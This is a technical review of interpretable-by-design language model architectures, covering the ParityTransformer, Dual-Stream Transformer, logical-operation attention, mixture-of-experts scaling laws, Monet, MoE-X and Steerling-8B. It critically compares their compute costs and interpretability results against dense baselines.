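In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) describe the ParityTransformer, which has a bottleneck before every MLP. "Parity" here refers to odd and even numbers, not to parity claims. The bottleneck rewrites the MLP's input as a weighted sum of a few features, 48 in most of their models, chosen from about 33,000. A sparse autoencoder does something similar to a model that has already been trained, but in the ParityTransformer the MLP receives only the rewritten input, so it can't use anything the features leave out.

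The main obstacle to training a model this way is memory. Each feature needs a direction, a list of numbers as long as the model's internal state. If every layer stored learned directions, the 1.3-billion-parameter model would grow to 4.5 billion parameters, and the chip would spend much of its time loading them. The ParityTransformer instead computes each direction from the feature's index as needed.

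It writes the feature's number in binary. For each entry of the direction, a fixed mask selects some of the binary digits. The entry is +1/√d if an even number of the selected digits are 1, and −1/√d if an odd number are, where d is the number of entries. For example, feature 5 is 101 in binary. If the mask selects the first and third digits, both are 1, so the entry is positive. If it selects the first and second, only one is 1, so the entry is negative.

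The masks come from the theory of error-correcting codes, in a construction that the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 suggested. They guarantee that any two directions overlap by at most

2/√d + 1/d

on a scale where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. For the larger model, with a d of 2,048, this is about 0.04, so features interfere with each other very little.

The model doesn't learn these directions during training. Mack and colleagues hypothesize that almost any set of nearly perpendicular directions will acquire meanings if the model has to use them sparsely. Many directions acquire two meanings, because positive and negative activations along the same direction usually represent unrelated concepts. The researchers therefore count them as separate features.

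Comparing the input with every feature would still be slow, so the model searches down a hierarchy. The input's 16 largest entries serve as the first features. In the three-level version, each of these has 256 "children" on the second level. The model scores at most 4,096 of the 32,768 features there and keeps 32. It then scores at most 8,192 of the 131,072 features on the third level and keeps 64. The two-level version stops after the second level. A child's direction is its parent's direction with a fixed pattern of sign changes, and the same patterns apply to every parent. The chip can therefore score children using dense multiplications, the kind it performs fastest, whereas OpenAI's scattered weights prevent this.

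The constraint covers only part of the network. Attention still reads the whole residual stream, including whatever the bottlenecks discard. When Mack and colleagues put bottlenecks before attention too, they reached a similar loss but found the features less interpretable. The MLPs are ordinary dense layers, so a reader can see which features go in but not how the MLPs combine them.

### The cost at two sizes

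Mack and colleagues trained their models on 20 billion tokens of educational web text. They then measured how many tokens a dense model with the same architecture needed to reach about the same loss, and how long each model took per token. Multiplying the ratio of token counts by the ratio of times per token gives the ratio of total training times.

| | 205 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
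|---|---|---|
| Loss, ParityTransformer | 3.158 | 2.808 |
| Loss, dense baseline | 3.135 | 2.828 |
| Tokens, ParityTransformer | 20 billion | 20 billion |
| Tokens, dense baseline | 2.13 billion | 3.0 billion |
| Ratio of tokens | 9.4 | 6.7 |
| Ratio of time per token | 1.47 | 1.22 |
| Total cost | 13.8 | 8.2 |

The paper gives a range of 8 to 14 for models with 1.3 billion parameters, but the upper end comes from the smaller model. At the rate Epoch AI reports, frontier training compute grows by a factor of 8.2 in about 16 months, while growing by the factor for OpenAI's sparse models takes three to four years.

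The figure of 13.8 for the small model is probably too low, because the model's loss is slightly worse than the baseline's. A three-level model of the same size almost exactly matches the baseline's loss, at 3.133, but takes 2.06 times as long per token. That puts the total at about 19.

The best ParityTransformer at each size also does slightly better than its baseline on the three other measures, which include the benchmarks HellaSwag and LAMBADA. Mack and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck puts no obvious limit on capability. However, most of their interpretability results at 1.3 billion parameters come from another variant, trained with two extra losses that encourage clearer features. Its loss of 2.842 is worse than the baseline's, and it answers 26.4% of LAMBADA questions correctly, compared with 29.3% for the baseline. The overhead of the model they examined most closely is therefore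 higher than the 8.2 in the table.

### Whether the cost is shrinking

If the total penalty kept falling at the rate seen between these two sizes, it would disappear at a little over 2 trillion parameters. But a line can be drawn through any two points, and one of the two ratios used to calculate the total is less reliable than the other.

The time ratio will plausibly keep falling as d grows. When d doubled from 1,024 to 2,048, the extra time per token fell from 47% to 22% for two-level models and from 106% to 55% for three-level ones. It should roughly halve with each doubling because, with a fixed number of active features, the work of searching for them grows in proportion to d, while the work of the ordinary matrix multiplications grows with d². The extra time should therefore become negligible in a very wide model that still uses 48 features per layer. But 48 may not be enough, since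 inneratom-ai's measurements suggest that larger dense models need more neurons per token.

The token ratio is hard to interpret because the models' training budgets were so uneven. By a common rule of thumb, a dense model uses compute best at about 20 tokens per parameter. The small ParityTransformer trained on nearly 100 tokens per parameter, where more text helps little, and this inflates its ratio. The large dense baseline trained on only 2.3. A smaller dense model trained on more text would probably have reached the same loss with less compute, so the true ratio at 1.3 billion parameters is likely higher than 8.2. Both problems exaggerate how much the ratio falls with scale.

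A difference in training schedules has the opposite effect. The large baseline completed its schedule, including the late fall in learning rate that lowers the loss, but Mack and colleagues stopped the small one at 2.13 billion of a planned 10 billion tokens, before its learning rate had started to fall. A completed run would have needed fewer tokens, which would raise the small model's ratio. The effect can be large, since another 1.3-billion-parameter baseline, also stopped early, needed 6.82 billion tokens to come within 1% of the ParityTransformer's loss. Using that run instead of the completed one would reduce the large model's token ratio from 6.7 to 2.9, a bigger change than the difference between the ratios at the two model sizes.

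The results therefore don't establish a trend in the total cost. Testing more model sizes and token budgets would help and would be fairly cheap, since training a 1.3-billion-parameter ParityTransformer costs about $640. But that run used only about 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs by the usual estimate, and training Grok 4 took about three million times as much.

### Results against sparse autoencoders

Mack and colleagues compared the ParityTransformer's features with those of sparse autoencoders trained on the dense baseline. The ParityTransformer did slightly better at sparse probing, scoring 0.802 against 0.786 and 0.769 for two kinds of autoencoder. Sparse probing tests whether a few features are enough to classify a text. The ParityTransformer also showed almost no feature absorption, which occurs when a general feature fails to fire in some cases where it should because a more specific feature fires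 instead.

The ParityTransformer did worse than the autoencoders at automated interpretation, scoring 0.796 against their 0.859 and 0.891. In this test, a language model describes a feature and then uses the description to predict where the feature fires. The lower score is a significant weakness, because the test comes closest to measuring whether people could understand the features. But Mack and colleagues cite evidence that autoencoders score nearly as well on networks with random weights as on trained ones, so a feature can be easy to describe even if the model doesn't use it.

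One test of whether a model actually uses its features was to change as few of them as possible to make it switch its answer, for instance from "he" to "she" after the name of an occupation. The ParityTransformer needed fewer edits on all three tasks. But the count favours it, because a single edit could replace one feature with another, while the same swap in an autoencoder took two edits. One of the tasks had only 17 to 23 usable examples per run.

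The ParityTransformer was also somewhat easier to steer towards a chosen subject, and its text stayed more fluent. Steering had only a weak effect in both models. On a scale from 0 to 2, the subject's presence peaked at about 0.23 in the ParityTransformer and 0.18 in the dense model.

### An adjustable constraint

Attention and the MLPs normally share one residual stream, which makes it hard to separate their contributions afterwards. Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, split this stream into a token stream, which only attention writes to, and a context stream, which only the MLPs write to. Most parts of the network still read the sum of the two.

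Kerce and Fox can adjust how much information attention heads exchange. In a dense model, a large weight matrix mixes all the heads' outputs. They can remove this mixing completely or allow only one number per pair of heads (Kronecker mixing). With six heads, Kronecker mixing replaces a matrix of about 266,000 numbers with a table of 36, and a person can read from the table which heads send information to which.

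The models have about 29 million parameters and were trained on grade-school teaching materials. The last column of the table below converts their losses into compute using Guide Labs' exponent of −0.060, which is only a rough approximation for such small models.

| Mixing between heads | Loss | Increase | Approximate compute cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2.42 | – | 1.0 |
| Kronecker in attention | 2.48 | 2.5% | 1.5 |
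| None in attention | 2.50 | 3.3% | 1.7 |
| None in attention or MLPs | 2.62 | 7.9% | 3.6 |

Kerce and Fox recommend Kronecker mixing and report that it raises the loss by 2.5%, but the dense model they compare it with already has two streams. In a separate experiment, splitting the stream raised the loss from 2.58 to 2.67, or 3.5%. If the two effects combine, the recommended design has a loss about 6% above an ordinary transformer's and needs about 2.7 times the compute.

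The measurements may also be less precise than these percentages imply. In another experiment, a model whose settings appear almost the same (six heads, Kronecker mixing, the same vocabulary and number of passes through the data) had a loss of 2.84 instead of 2.48. The paper doesn't explain this difference, which is several times larger than the performance gap it measures.

The evidence that the constraint helps is modest. In the model without mixing in its attention, one head found the word that a pronoun refers to in 48% of cases, while heads in the dense model did so in 25% to 30%. Kerce and Fox also sharpened attention at test time until each token drew mostly on a single earlier token. The loss rose by 16% with Kronecker mixing, 20% in the dense model and 27% without mixing. They interpret this robustness as evidence that the models learn discrete algorithms, but the dense model was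 about as robust, so the constraint can't be responsible for most of it.

All the models are the same size, so the study doesn't show how the performance penalty of the interpretable design changes with scale. Kerce and Fox warn that the penalty may grow, because more varied text may require computation spread across many heads.

### Logical operations in place of ordinary values

*Legible-by-Construction* (Oskin, 2026) makes the strongest claim of parity. An attention head selects which earlier tokens to read and what information to copy from them. That information, called the value, is a list of numbers with no fixed scale. Oskin passes each number through a sigmoid, which maps it to between 0 and 1, so that it can represent the degree to which some feature is present.

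A second version combines pairs of these numbers:

A and B = A × B

A and not B = A × (1 − B)

If A is 0.9 and B is 0.2, the results are 0.18 and 0.72. Some MLP units use the same operations, and others track whether a feature has appeared earlier in the text. The model can still use the results in any way. When Oskin instead tied a head's output to particular words, its values stopped varying with the text.

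Training also includes up to two penalties. One pushes the numbers towards either 0 or 1, and the other pushes them towards 0 so that features fire rarely.

The logical units make up only a quarter or half of each MLP. The rest are ordinary units, which Oskin kept because a model whose MLPs had only logical units failed to train. Much of the computation can therefore bypass the logical units. Even the logical units can be hard to understand. One that promotes superlatives such as "best" and "greatest" computes "A and not B" from two features that both respond to words like "the" and "his", and Oskin doesn't claim to know why this works.

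Oskin trained each of these models and a 125-million-parameter baseline once, then compared them on three benchmarks. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, BLiMP tests whether it can tell which of two sentences is grammatical, and ARC-Easy consists of school science questions.

| Model | LAMBADA | BLiMP | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA, second pass | BLiMP, second pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
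| Baseline | 25.4% | 80.7% | 41.2% | 27.5% | 82.3% |
| Quarter logical, first penalty | 24.7% | 80.6% | 39.4% | 26.4% | 80.9% |
| Half logical, first penalty | 26.1% | 79.8% | 39.9% | 26.2% | 79.3% |
| Half logical, both penalties | 26.6% | 81.6% | 39.4% | – | – |

The last two columns show scores after a second pass through the training text. Oskin interprets all these results as parity. The model with both penalties has the best LAMBADA and BLiMP scores after one pass, but it is a poor example of readability because the inputs to its logical units are almost always off. Only 1.9% of them are above 0.9 at a given token, compared with 17.5% in the model with the first penalty alone.

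### What these benchmarks can detect

Oskin rightly leaves out a fourth benchmark, WinoGrande, because every model scored at chance. WinoGrande offers two answers per question, so two models that can't do the task will both score about 50% and appear equal, however different they are. More questions wouldn't help, because neither model has the ability the test measures.

Models of GPT-2 size score at chance on many benchmarks, and a tie at chance is no evidence of parity. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues studied fifty training runs of models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. Every size scored at chance on WinoGrande, ARC-Challenge and two other tests. Scores on ARC-Easy and LAMBADA were above chance.

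Even benchmarks on which models score above chance can be too coarse to reveal a large difference in compute. Oskin counts LAMBADA scores from about 22% to 27% as parity, along with BLiMP scores within 3 points of the baseline and ARC-Easy scores within 5. Doubling the baseline's compute with a second pass through the training text raised its scores by only 2.1 points on LAMBADA and 1.6 on BLiMP. By this standard, a constrained model could need twice the baseline's compute to match it and still count as equal.

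Some results suggest a real deficit. All 27 constrained models in the paper scored below the baseline on ARC-Easy, by an average of 1.9 points. Oskin attributes this to chance variation between runs, which is possible because all 27 comparisons use the same baseline, and one lucky baseline run would make every other model look worse. The results from the second training pass are more worrying. LAMBADA perplexity fell to 78.1 for the baseline but only to 98.2 and 94.6 for the two logical models that continued training, although one of them had nearly tied with the baseline after the first pass.

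Repeated training runs would show how much of this is luck. Van der Wal and colleagues found that average scores were usually stable when only the random seed changed, but two of their ten largest models had sudden spikes in loss and unusual scores. Agreement on individual answers across seeds was also only moderate.

A finer measure would help too. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) used existing models trained on 25 datasets to measure how often the better of two datasets at 150 million parameters was still better at 1 billion. HellaSwag accuracy at the smaller size predicted the right order for 74% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Comparing models by the probability they gave the correct answer, adjusted for its length, raised this to 95%. That probability can improve long before a model starts choosing the right answer. On ARC-Easy both measures gave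 93%, so the ARC-Easy deficit in Oskin's paper may deserve more weight than it gets there. However, differences between datasets may be easier to detect than differences between architectures.

Oskin reports that perplexity during training is flat, at about 29 to 30 for every model that combines logical attention and MLPs. Even this range could hide a meaningful drop in compute efficiency, because perplexities of 29 and 30 differ by 1% in loss, which corresponds to about 18% more compute.

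A close match in perplexity also does not guarantee equal ability. In an earlier paper, *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), Oskin put logical operations only in the MLPs. The perplexity gap shrank from 0.11 after one pass (19.11 against 19.00) to 0.04 after two (18.36 against 18.32), while the model's deficit on BLiMP grew from 1.9 points to 3.3, mostly on particular kinds of grammar. Adding units that track earlier features closed the BLiMP gap after one pass and halved it after two.

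Small experiments can also mislead about which constraint to choose. In a 4-layer pilot, Oskin found that the best design used logical operations in every attention head. At 12 layers, that design no longer had an advantage.

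## Modular models built from many experts

Mixture-of-experts models divide parts of the network into separate modules, called experts, and run only a few of them for each token. Developers adopted this structural constraint to save compute. An early scaling law predicted that the saving would disappear in very large models, but later work found that it grows with model size, and the design is now common in frontier models. Researchers still disagree about whether the experts have functions that people can name.

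### How a mixture works

In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through the whole MLP in each layer. A mixture-of-experts layer has many MLPs side by side, along with a small router that scores each one for the current token. The model converts the scores into weights, keeps only the experts with the highest weights and adds up their outputs:

output = Σ gᵢ × Eᵢ(x)

where x is the model's internal state at that token, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ is its weight. If 2 of 64 experts run, the layer stores 64 MLPs but does the work of two. According to Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, such models can use as little as 2% to 15% of their parameters for each token.

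Routers trained without a countermeasure tend to send most tokens to a few experts, which leaves the others undertrained. Developers usually add a load-balancing loss, which penalizes uneven use of the experts.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, say that mixtures of experts are the dominant choice for scaling language models, mainly because they are computationally efficient. The clearest examples are open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. They include DeepSeek-V3, Moonshot's Kimi K2, OpenAI's gpt-oss and, from 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion per token. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed models by about four months.

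### The forecast that routing would stop helping

Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, fitted a scaling law to 168 models, including dense baselines. The others had between 2 and 512 experts per routed layer and used one of three routing methods. In its basic form, the law is

log L = a log N + b log E + c log N log E + d

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters that each token uses and E is the number of experts. The full version adjusts E so that very small and very large numbers of experts have a limited effect.

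The coefficient c determines how the benefit of routing changes with size. It was positive for all three methods, so adding experts helps less as N grows. For the best method, b was −0.108 and c was 0.009. With these values, ten times as many experts would lower the loss by about 8% at 100 million active parameters and by 4% at 10 billion. The benefit reaches zero when log N equals −b/c. Clark and colleagues put this point at 937 billion parameters for the best method and at about 85 billion for the other two.

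This extrapolated well beyond the models they had trained. The largest had 200 billion total parameters but used only a small share of them for each token. Routing helped a great deal at small sizes, where a model with 5 million active parameters and 128 experts performed as well as a dense model with 55 million.

Clark and colleagues trained every model on 130 billion tokens, regardless of size. They warned that the crossover points depended heavily on this number and would probably rise with more training.

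### The forecast that it would help more

In *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) varied training length and expert size. They defined granularity, G, as the width of an ordinary MLP divided by the width of one expert. With a G of 8, each expert is an eighth of the usual size and each token goes to eight experts instead of one, so the experts do the same total computation per token.

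*The power of fine-grained experts* (2025) gives an example of why smaller experts can help. Suppose a model has to handle three topics in three languages. If each token goes to one expert, the model needs nine experts, one for every combination. If each token goes to two smaller experts, the model needs only six, one for each topic and one for each language.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted their law to more than 100 training runs:

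L = c + (g/G^γ + a)/N^α + b/D^β

Here N is the total number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The first term, c, is the floor on the loss, the second falls as the model grows, and the third falls with more training text. Raising the granularity G from 1 to 16 lowers the second term by about 8%. The formula fitted to dense models is the same but has no granularity term. The exponent β was 0.147 for mixtures and 0.127 for dense models, so mixtures gain more from additional text.

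With the best model size and training length for each compute budget, a mixture-of-experts model trained with 10²⁰ FLOPs is calculated to match a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute. The calculated advantage exceeds 40 times at 10²⁵ FLOPs.

Krajewski and colleagues attribute the earlier forecast to its fixed training length of 130 billion tokens. At the predicted crossover of 937 billion parameters, that is about one token for every seven parameters, far below the usual 20 tokens per parameter. The forecast therefore compared severely undertrained models, and Krajewski and colleagues argue that dense models do better when undertrained.

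However, their own coefficients suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. With 130 billion tokens, full-sized experts and a trillion active parameters, the formula predicts a loss of about 1.73 for the mixture and 2.01 for a dense model, and the mixture's predicted loss stays lower at larger sizes. The two laws have different mathematical forms, and Clark and colleagues put experts in every other MLP, while Krajewski and colleagues put them in every MLP. Either difference could have contributed to the disagreement.

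The optimistic forecast was also a long extrapolation. The model sizes and token counts that Krajewski and colleagues report imply that none of their mixtures used more than about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. Their prediction for 10²⁵ FLOPs is at more than 100,000 times that compute.

### What later measurements add

Later work supports a large advantage, though perhaps a smaller one than Krajewski's forecast implies. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) also finds that the advantage grows with compute. It predicts that at 10²² FLOPs, a mixture using 3.1% of its parameters per token would need less than a seventh of a dense model's compute. Krajewski's figure at that scale is a 20- to 40-fold advantage, though for a somewhat sparser design. The newer law was fitted to mixtures with a less than sixfold advantage and accurately predicted the results of those with a larger one, though this is a limited test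 of extrapolation.

A theoretical analysis, *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), finds that adding experts can mainly change the constants in a scaling law rather than its exponents. In that case, the advantage of adding experts would be a roughly constant multiple across scales.

Comparisons at equal compute favour mixtures over dense models, because they don't count the memory a mixture needs to store parameters it rarely uses. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Li, Xuyang et al., 2025) therefore also held total parameters and training data equal. A mixture still outperformed the dense model if it used a suitable share of its parameters per token. It needed more tokens to use the same compute, because it does less computation per token, but it could get them by training on the same text repeatedly. *Joint MoE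 Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro et al., 2025) likewise concludes from more than 280 runs that mixtures can make better use of a fixed amount of memory than dense models.

Mixtures lose some of their compute advantage on real hardware. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) points out that scaling laws for mixtures ignore how efficiently a design runs on actual chips. In measurements from *X-MoD* (2026), a mixture with the same FLOPs per token as a dense model processed 34% fewer training tokens per second and needed 73% more memory. With the same slowdown, a design with a sevenfold compute advantage would still train four to five times as fast as its dense equivalent.

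### Monet's 262,144 experts

Interpretability researchers hoped that splitting a network into modules would separate its concepts. With only a few experts per layer, each expert has to cover many unrelated subjects, so *Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) gave every layer 262,144 experts.

Storing so many separate experts would take far too much memory. Monet instead stores 512 first halves and 512 second halves and combines every possible pair to form 262,144 experts. In one version, the first half reads the input and the second writes the output. In the other, each half contains part of both steps. The ParityTransformer similarly avoids storing a separate direction for each of its features.

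Park and colleagues trained Monet and LLaMA-style dense baselines on 100 billion tokens. The table shows the average accuracy of the better version of Monet on eight benchmarks, with zero and five examples in the prompt.

| Parameters, dense / Monet | Dense, no examples | Monet, no examples | Dense, five examples | Monet, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 770M / 850M | 46.3% | 45.3% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
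| 1.3B / 1.4B | 48.4% | 47.8% | 51.8% | 51.0% |
| 3.8B / 4.1B | 52.0% | 51.1% | 56.7% | 55.0% |

Park and colleagues describe Monet as competitive. It trails the dense models by about a point in most of these comparisons, but the gap doesn't appear to narrow with size and is widest when the largest model is given five examples. By interpolation between the dense models, the 4.1-billion-parameter Monet performs like a dense model with roughly 2.6 to 2.9 billion parameters.

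Monet does about as much computation as a dense model with the same total number of parameters, so it also loses the main advantage of a mixture of experts. It has so many experts that running a different selection for each token would be inefficient, so it computes all the expert halves for every token and gives most of them a weight of zero.

Some of Monet's experts have recognisable subjects. One responds to "Bay" in place names such as "Bay Area", and another to "Bay" in "Bayesian". To test whether experts contain separable knowledge, Park and colleagues deleted those that the router used mainly for one subject. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, accuracy fell by an average of 2.7 percentage points in the targeted subject and usually changed by about a point or less in the others. But a Monet of this size answers only about 35% of MMLU questions correctly, and guessing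 would give 25%, so the deletions removed only about a quarter of the model's margin over guessing.

The result was clearer for programming languages. Deleting the experts for one language lowered the share of problems the model could solve in that language by 9 to 31 percentage points, depending on the language. The average drop in the other languages was less than 2 points.

### MoE-X and a test on chess

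In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) designed MoE-X to make the neurons inside each expert readable. The model has eight experts per layer and runs two for each token. Its ReLU activation function sets negative values to zero, which reduced the average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to 166. The router also estimates how many neurons each expert would activate and picks the experts with the fewest.

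Yang and colleagues tested readability on models trained to predict chess moves, because the board position provides a known answer to compare with. They measured coverage, which is how well the best single neuron detects each property of the board, such as a piece on a given square, and reconstruction, which is how well the neurons together reveal the whole position. All the models used the same number of parameters per token.

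| Model | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, GPT-2 style | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense with SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Monet, more readable version | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Switch, an ordinary mixture | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Using a mixture at all produced most of the improvement in coverage, and ReLU produced most of the further gain in reconstruction. SoLU and Monet, both designed to be readable, scored below the ordinary dense model. Yang and colleagues conclude that many claims of improved interpretability lack strong empirical support. But the test may be unfair to Monet, because it scores neurons in one layer, whereas Park and colleagues treat whole experts as the readable units.

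Yang and colleagues report that MoE-X has lower perplexity than GPT-2 on web text, at 19.4 against 22.8 for the small models and 14.8 against 17.2 for the medium ones. But the MoE-X models use 180 million and 555 million parameters per token, about 50% more than the corresponding GPT-2 models. Switch, an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, is a fairer baseline. MoE-X had lower perplexity than Switch in three of eight comparisons across two sizes and four test sets, so it roughly matches Switch at these sizes.

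*Interpretable by Construction* describes a later project that builds on Monet, with models below one billion parameters. It acknowledges that the project has not yet demonstrated readable experts or competitive performance at scale. A commenter points out that training such a model to predict text can hide meaning in combinations of experts. For example, one expert alone could mean "dog", another alone "cat", and both together "bird". Someone who labelled each expert separately would miss "bird".

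### Whether ordinary experts have nameable jobs

Most developers use mixtures without any such modification. Herbst and colleagues argue that these mixtures are already easier to interpret than dense models. In 12 models, they measured how well a few neurons could predict whether a concept was present, using 58 concepts such as parts of speech and elements of code. Neurons in experts did better than neurons in dense models, especially when they used only one neuron. The advantage was larger in models that use a smaller share of their experts per token.

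The method favours mixtures in one respect. Herbst and colleagues tested each expert's neurons only on tokens routed to that expert, so the router had already partly sorted the tokens.

They also had a language model write a one-sentence label for each of several hundred experts. Another model then used the labels to tell whether an expert was active in a passage, and most labels scored above 0.8 out of 1. The experts often had narrow jobs, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. In sentences written to trigger a particular expert, that expert usually ranked among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the expected word.

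Lasy and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion by examining what makes the router select an expert. They used a sparse autoencoder to find the 20 features that best predicted each expert's selection, then sorted descriptions of the features into about 50 groups by meaning. If each expert covered a single subject, its features should fall into one group. In gpt-oss-20b, they fell into an average of 11.3 groups, compared with about 16.6 expected from random assignment. Experts are therefore more coherent than random sets of features but still cover many subjects. This average may exaggerate the variety, since a broad subject such as medicine could span several groups.

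Load balancing is one possible explanation. A batch of training text may contain only a few subjects, but the load-balancing loss pushes the router to spread its tokens over all the experts. Tokens from a single subject would then go to experts for different subjects, which works against specialisation. Combining unrelated subjects in one expert may also cause less interference, because such subjects rarely occur together.

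Lasy and colleagues had a language model predict when each expert would be selected, based on a description of that expert. It scored 0.49 when the descriptions combined several features and 0.30 when they were based on the tokens the expert receives. Even the better descriptions leave much of the routing unexplained.

Other studies cast doubt on specialisation by subject. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) describes a "standing committee" of experts that are active in nearly every subject. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) attributes routing to the geometry of the model's internal states, which need not match human categories. In *OLMoE*, an open mixture-of-experts model, Park and colleagues found no experts that met their criterion for specialising in an MMLU subject.

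More recent work again finds experts that can be named. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) labels all 128 experts in one layer of a model. One label is "Java and Android programming", while another, "graph algorithms and blockchain protocols", covers two quite different subjects. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) looks for specialised neurons both within and across experts, since one expert can handle several subjects.

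These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Herbst and colleagues labelled experts from the passages where those experts contributed most strongly, while Lasy and colleagues tried to explain when the router selects an expert at all. An expert can have a clear main function and still process many unrelated tokens. Even an accurate label describes only when an expert is active or which words it promotes, not the computation inside it.

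Frontier developers adopted mixture-of-experts models because they save enough compute to justify their extra memory and more complicated training. The developers didn't need the experts to be readable, and load balancing may make them less so. Monet shows that designing for readability can eliminate the compute saving. MoE-X keeps the saving, which makes it the more plausible candidate for large models, but Yang and colleagues tested it only up to 555 million active parameters.

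## Steerling-8B and its scaling laws

Steerling-8B is a language model with 8 billion parameters and a layer of named concepts just before its output. Guide Labs released it in 2026, along with scaling laws fitted to smaller models with and without that layer. The company concludes that interpretability lowers performance by a small, fixed amount at every size. Its own fits don't support a fixed gap, because the two kinds of model improve at different rates. The design includes a bypass around the concept layer, and there is no ordinary 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same data to compare it with.

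### Splitting the final state

Steerling-8B is a diffusion model, which learns by filling in hidden tokens instead of predicting the next one. It processes text in blocks of 64 tokens. Within a block, it can use the context on both sides and fill in several tokens at once, but it can't look ahead to later blocks. Guide Labs chose diffusion partly because concepts often span several tokens. Training also teaches the model to handle hidden tokens, so a user can measure how much a word in the prompt matters by comparing it with a hidden token.

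The model's 32 transformer layers produce a final state h for each token, a list of 4,096 numbers. Before the output matrix W turns this state into token scores, Steerling splits it into three parts:

h = k + u + r

Here k is a weighted sum of known concepts, drawn from a library of 33,732 whose names the developers fixed before training. The second part, u, is a weighted sum of 101,196 discovered concepts, which the model forms during training and which start without names. The residual r is whatever the concepts leave out. The output matrix W is linear, so the score of a token y is an exact sum:

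score(y) = k·W_y + u·W_y + r·W_y

Each of the first two terms is a sum of contributions from individual concepts. In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 discovered concepts contribute at each token.

The sum would be exact even if the concepts were wrong. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) breaks Steerling's computation into steps, and the last two subtract the concepts from the state to get the residual and then add them back. Suppose the state gives the word "risk" a score of 5, with 2 from known concepts, 2.4 from discovered concepts and 0.6 from the residual. If the model had missed a relevant known concept and known concepts contributed only 1, the residual would rise to 1.6 and the score would still be 5. As in PRISM, the readable layer doesn't restrict what the finished model can compute. Any loss of performance must come from how the model was trained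 or from the compute the layer uses.

### How the concepts got their names

To build the library, Guide Labs split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and had a language model tag each passage with words and phrases. A program sorted the roughly 14 million different tags into 80,000 groups by meaning, and a language model rated how coherent each group was. Guide Labs discarded about 17,000 groups, had the model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. Nearly all the resulting concepts are subjects, such as investing or fire resistance, but about 130 cover tone, references to demographic groups, and topics related to AI alignment.

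A smaller model then labelled all 11 billion passages of the training corpus. By the usual estimate of two operations per parameter per token, this took about 2% as much compute as training Steerling. The compute comparisons exclude this labelling, but it would be an even smaller fraction of the training compute for a larger model trained on the same text.

The concept names are better than the labelling of passages. In a blind test on 34 concepts, people saw words typical of each concept and rated how well several names fitted them. The library's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. In an earlier test on 100 concepts, however, annotators found 17% of the word lists incoherent. When a language model checked labels on new passages, it gave them an average relevance of 2.94 out of 5, where 3 means the concept is moderately present.

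### Training the concept layer

Because the model could put everything in the residual, Guide Labs added three losses to the usual one for predicting tokens. The first is a concept loss, which compares the model's concept probabilities with the labels. A label says that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage but not where, so the model combines its probabilities for the individual tokens:

P(concept in passage) = 1 − Π (1 − p_t)

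where p_t is the probability that token t expresses the concept. Two tokens at 0.5 each give a passage probability of 0.75. A reconstruction loss trains the discovered concepts to reproduce whatever remains of h after subtracting the correctly labelled known concepts. Finally, an independence loss penalises correlations between k and u, so that they don't encode the same information twice.

Training also removes the residual at random, in 10% of cases during the main run and 30% in a shorter final stage, so that the model learns to work without it. To limit leakage, Guide Labs replaces the model's predicted known concepts with the true labels, always at first and half the time later in the main run. It phases this out in the final stage because no labels will be available when people use the model. During that stage, the token loss can again push hidden information into the concept scores.

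### The sweeps with and without concepts

Guide Labs ran its sweeps on autoregressive and diffusion models, each with and without the concept layer, and fitted a scaling law to each type. It estimated the floors in a separate fit to all the models of each type.

| Model | Loss exponent | 90% interval | Fitted floor (nats) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 | −0.062 to −0.058 | 1.86 | 1.52 to 1.93 |
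| Autoregressive with concepts | −0.070 | −0.072 to −0.067 | 1.19 | 0.61 to 1.36 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.057 to −0.049 | 2.66 | 1.95 to 2.84 |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | −0.074 to −0.070 | 1.94 | 1.00 to 2.10 |

Guide Labs describes these results as covering three orders of magnitude of compute, but the budgets for the ordinary models span only 1.2 orders (6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOPs) and those for the concept models 1.5 (10¹⁹ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ FLOPs). The range exceeds three orders only when it includes Steerling-8B, which has no ordinary counterpart.

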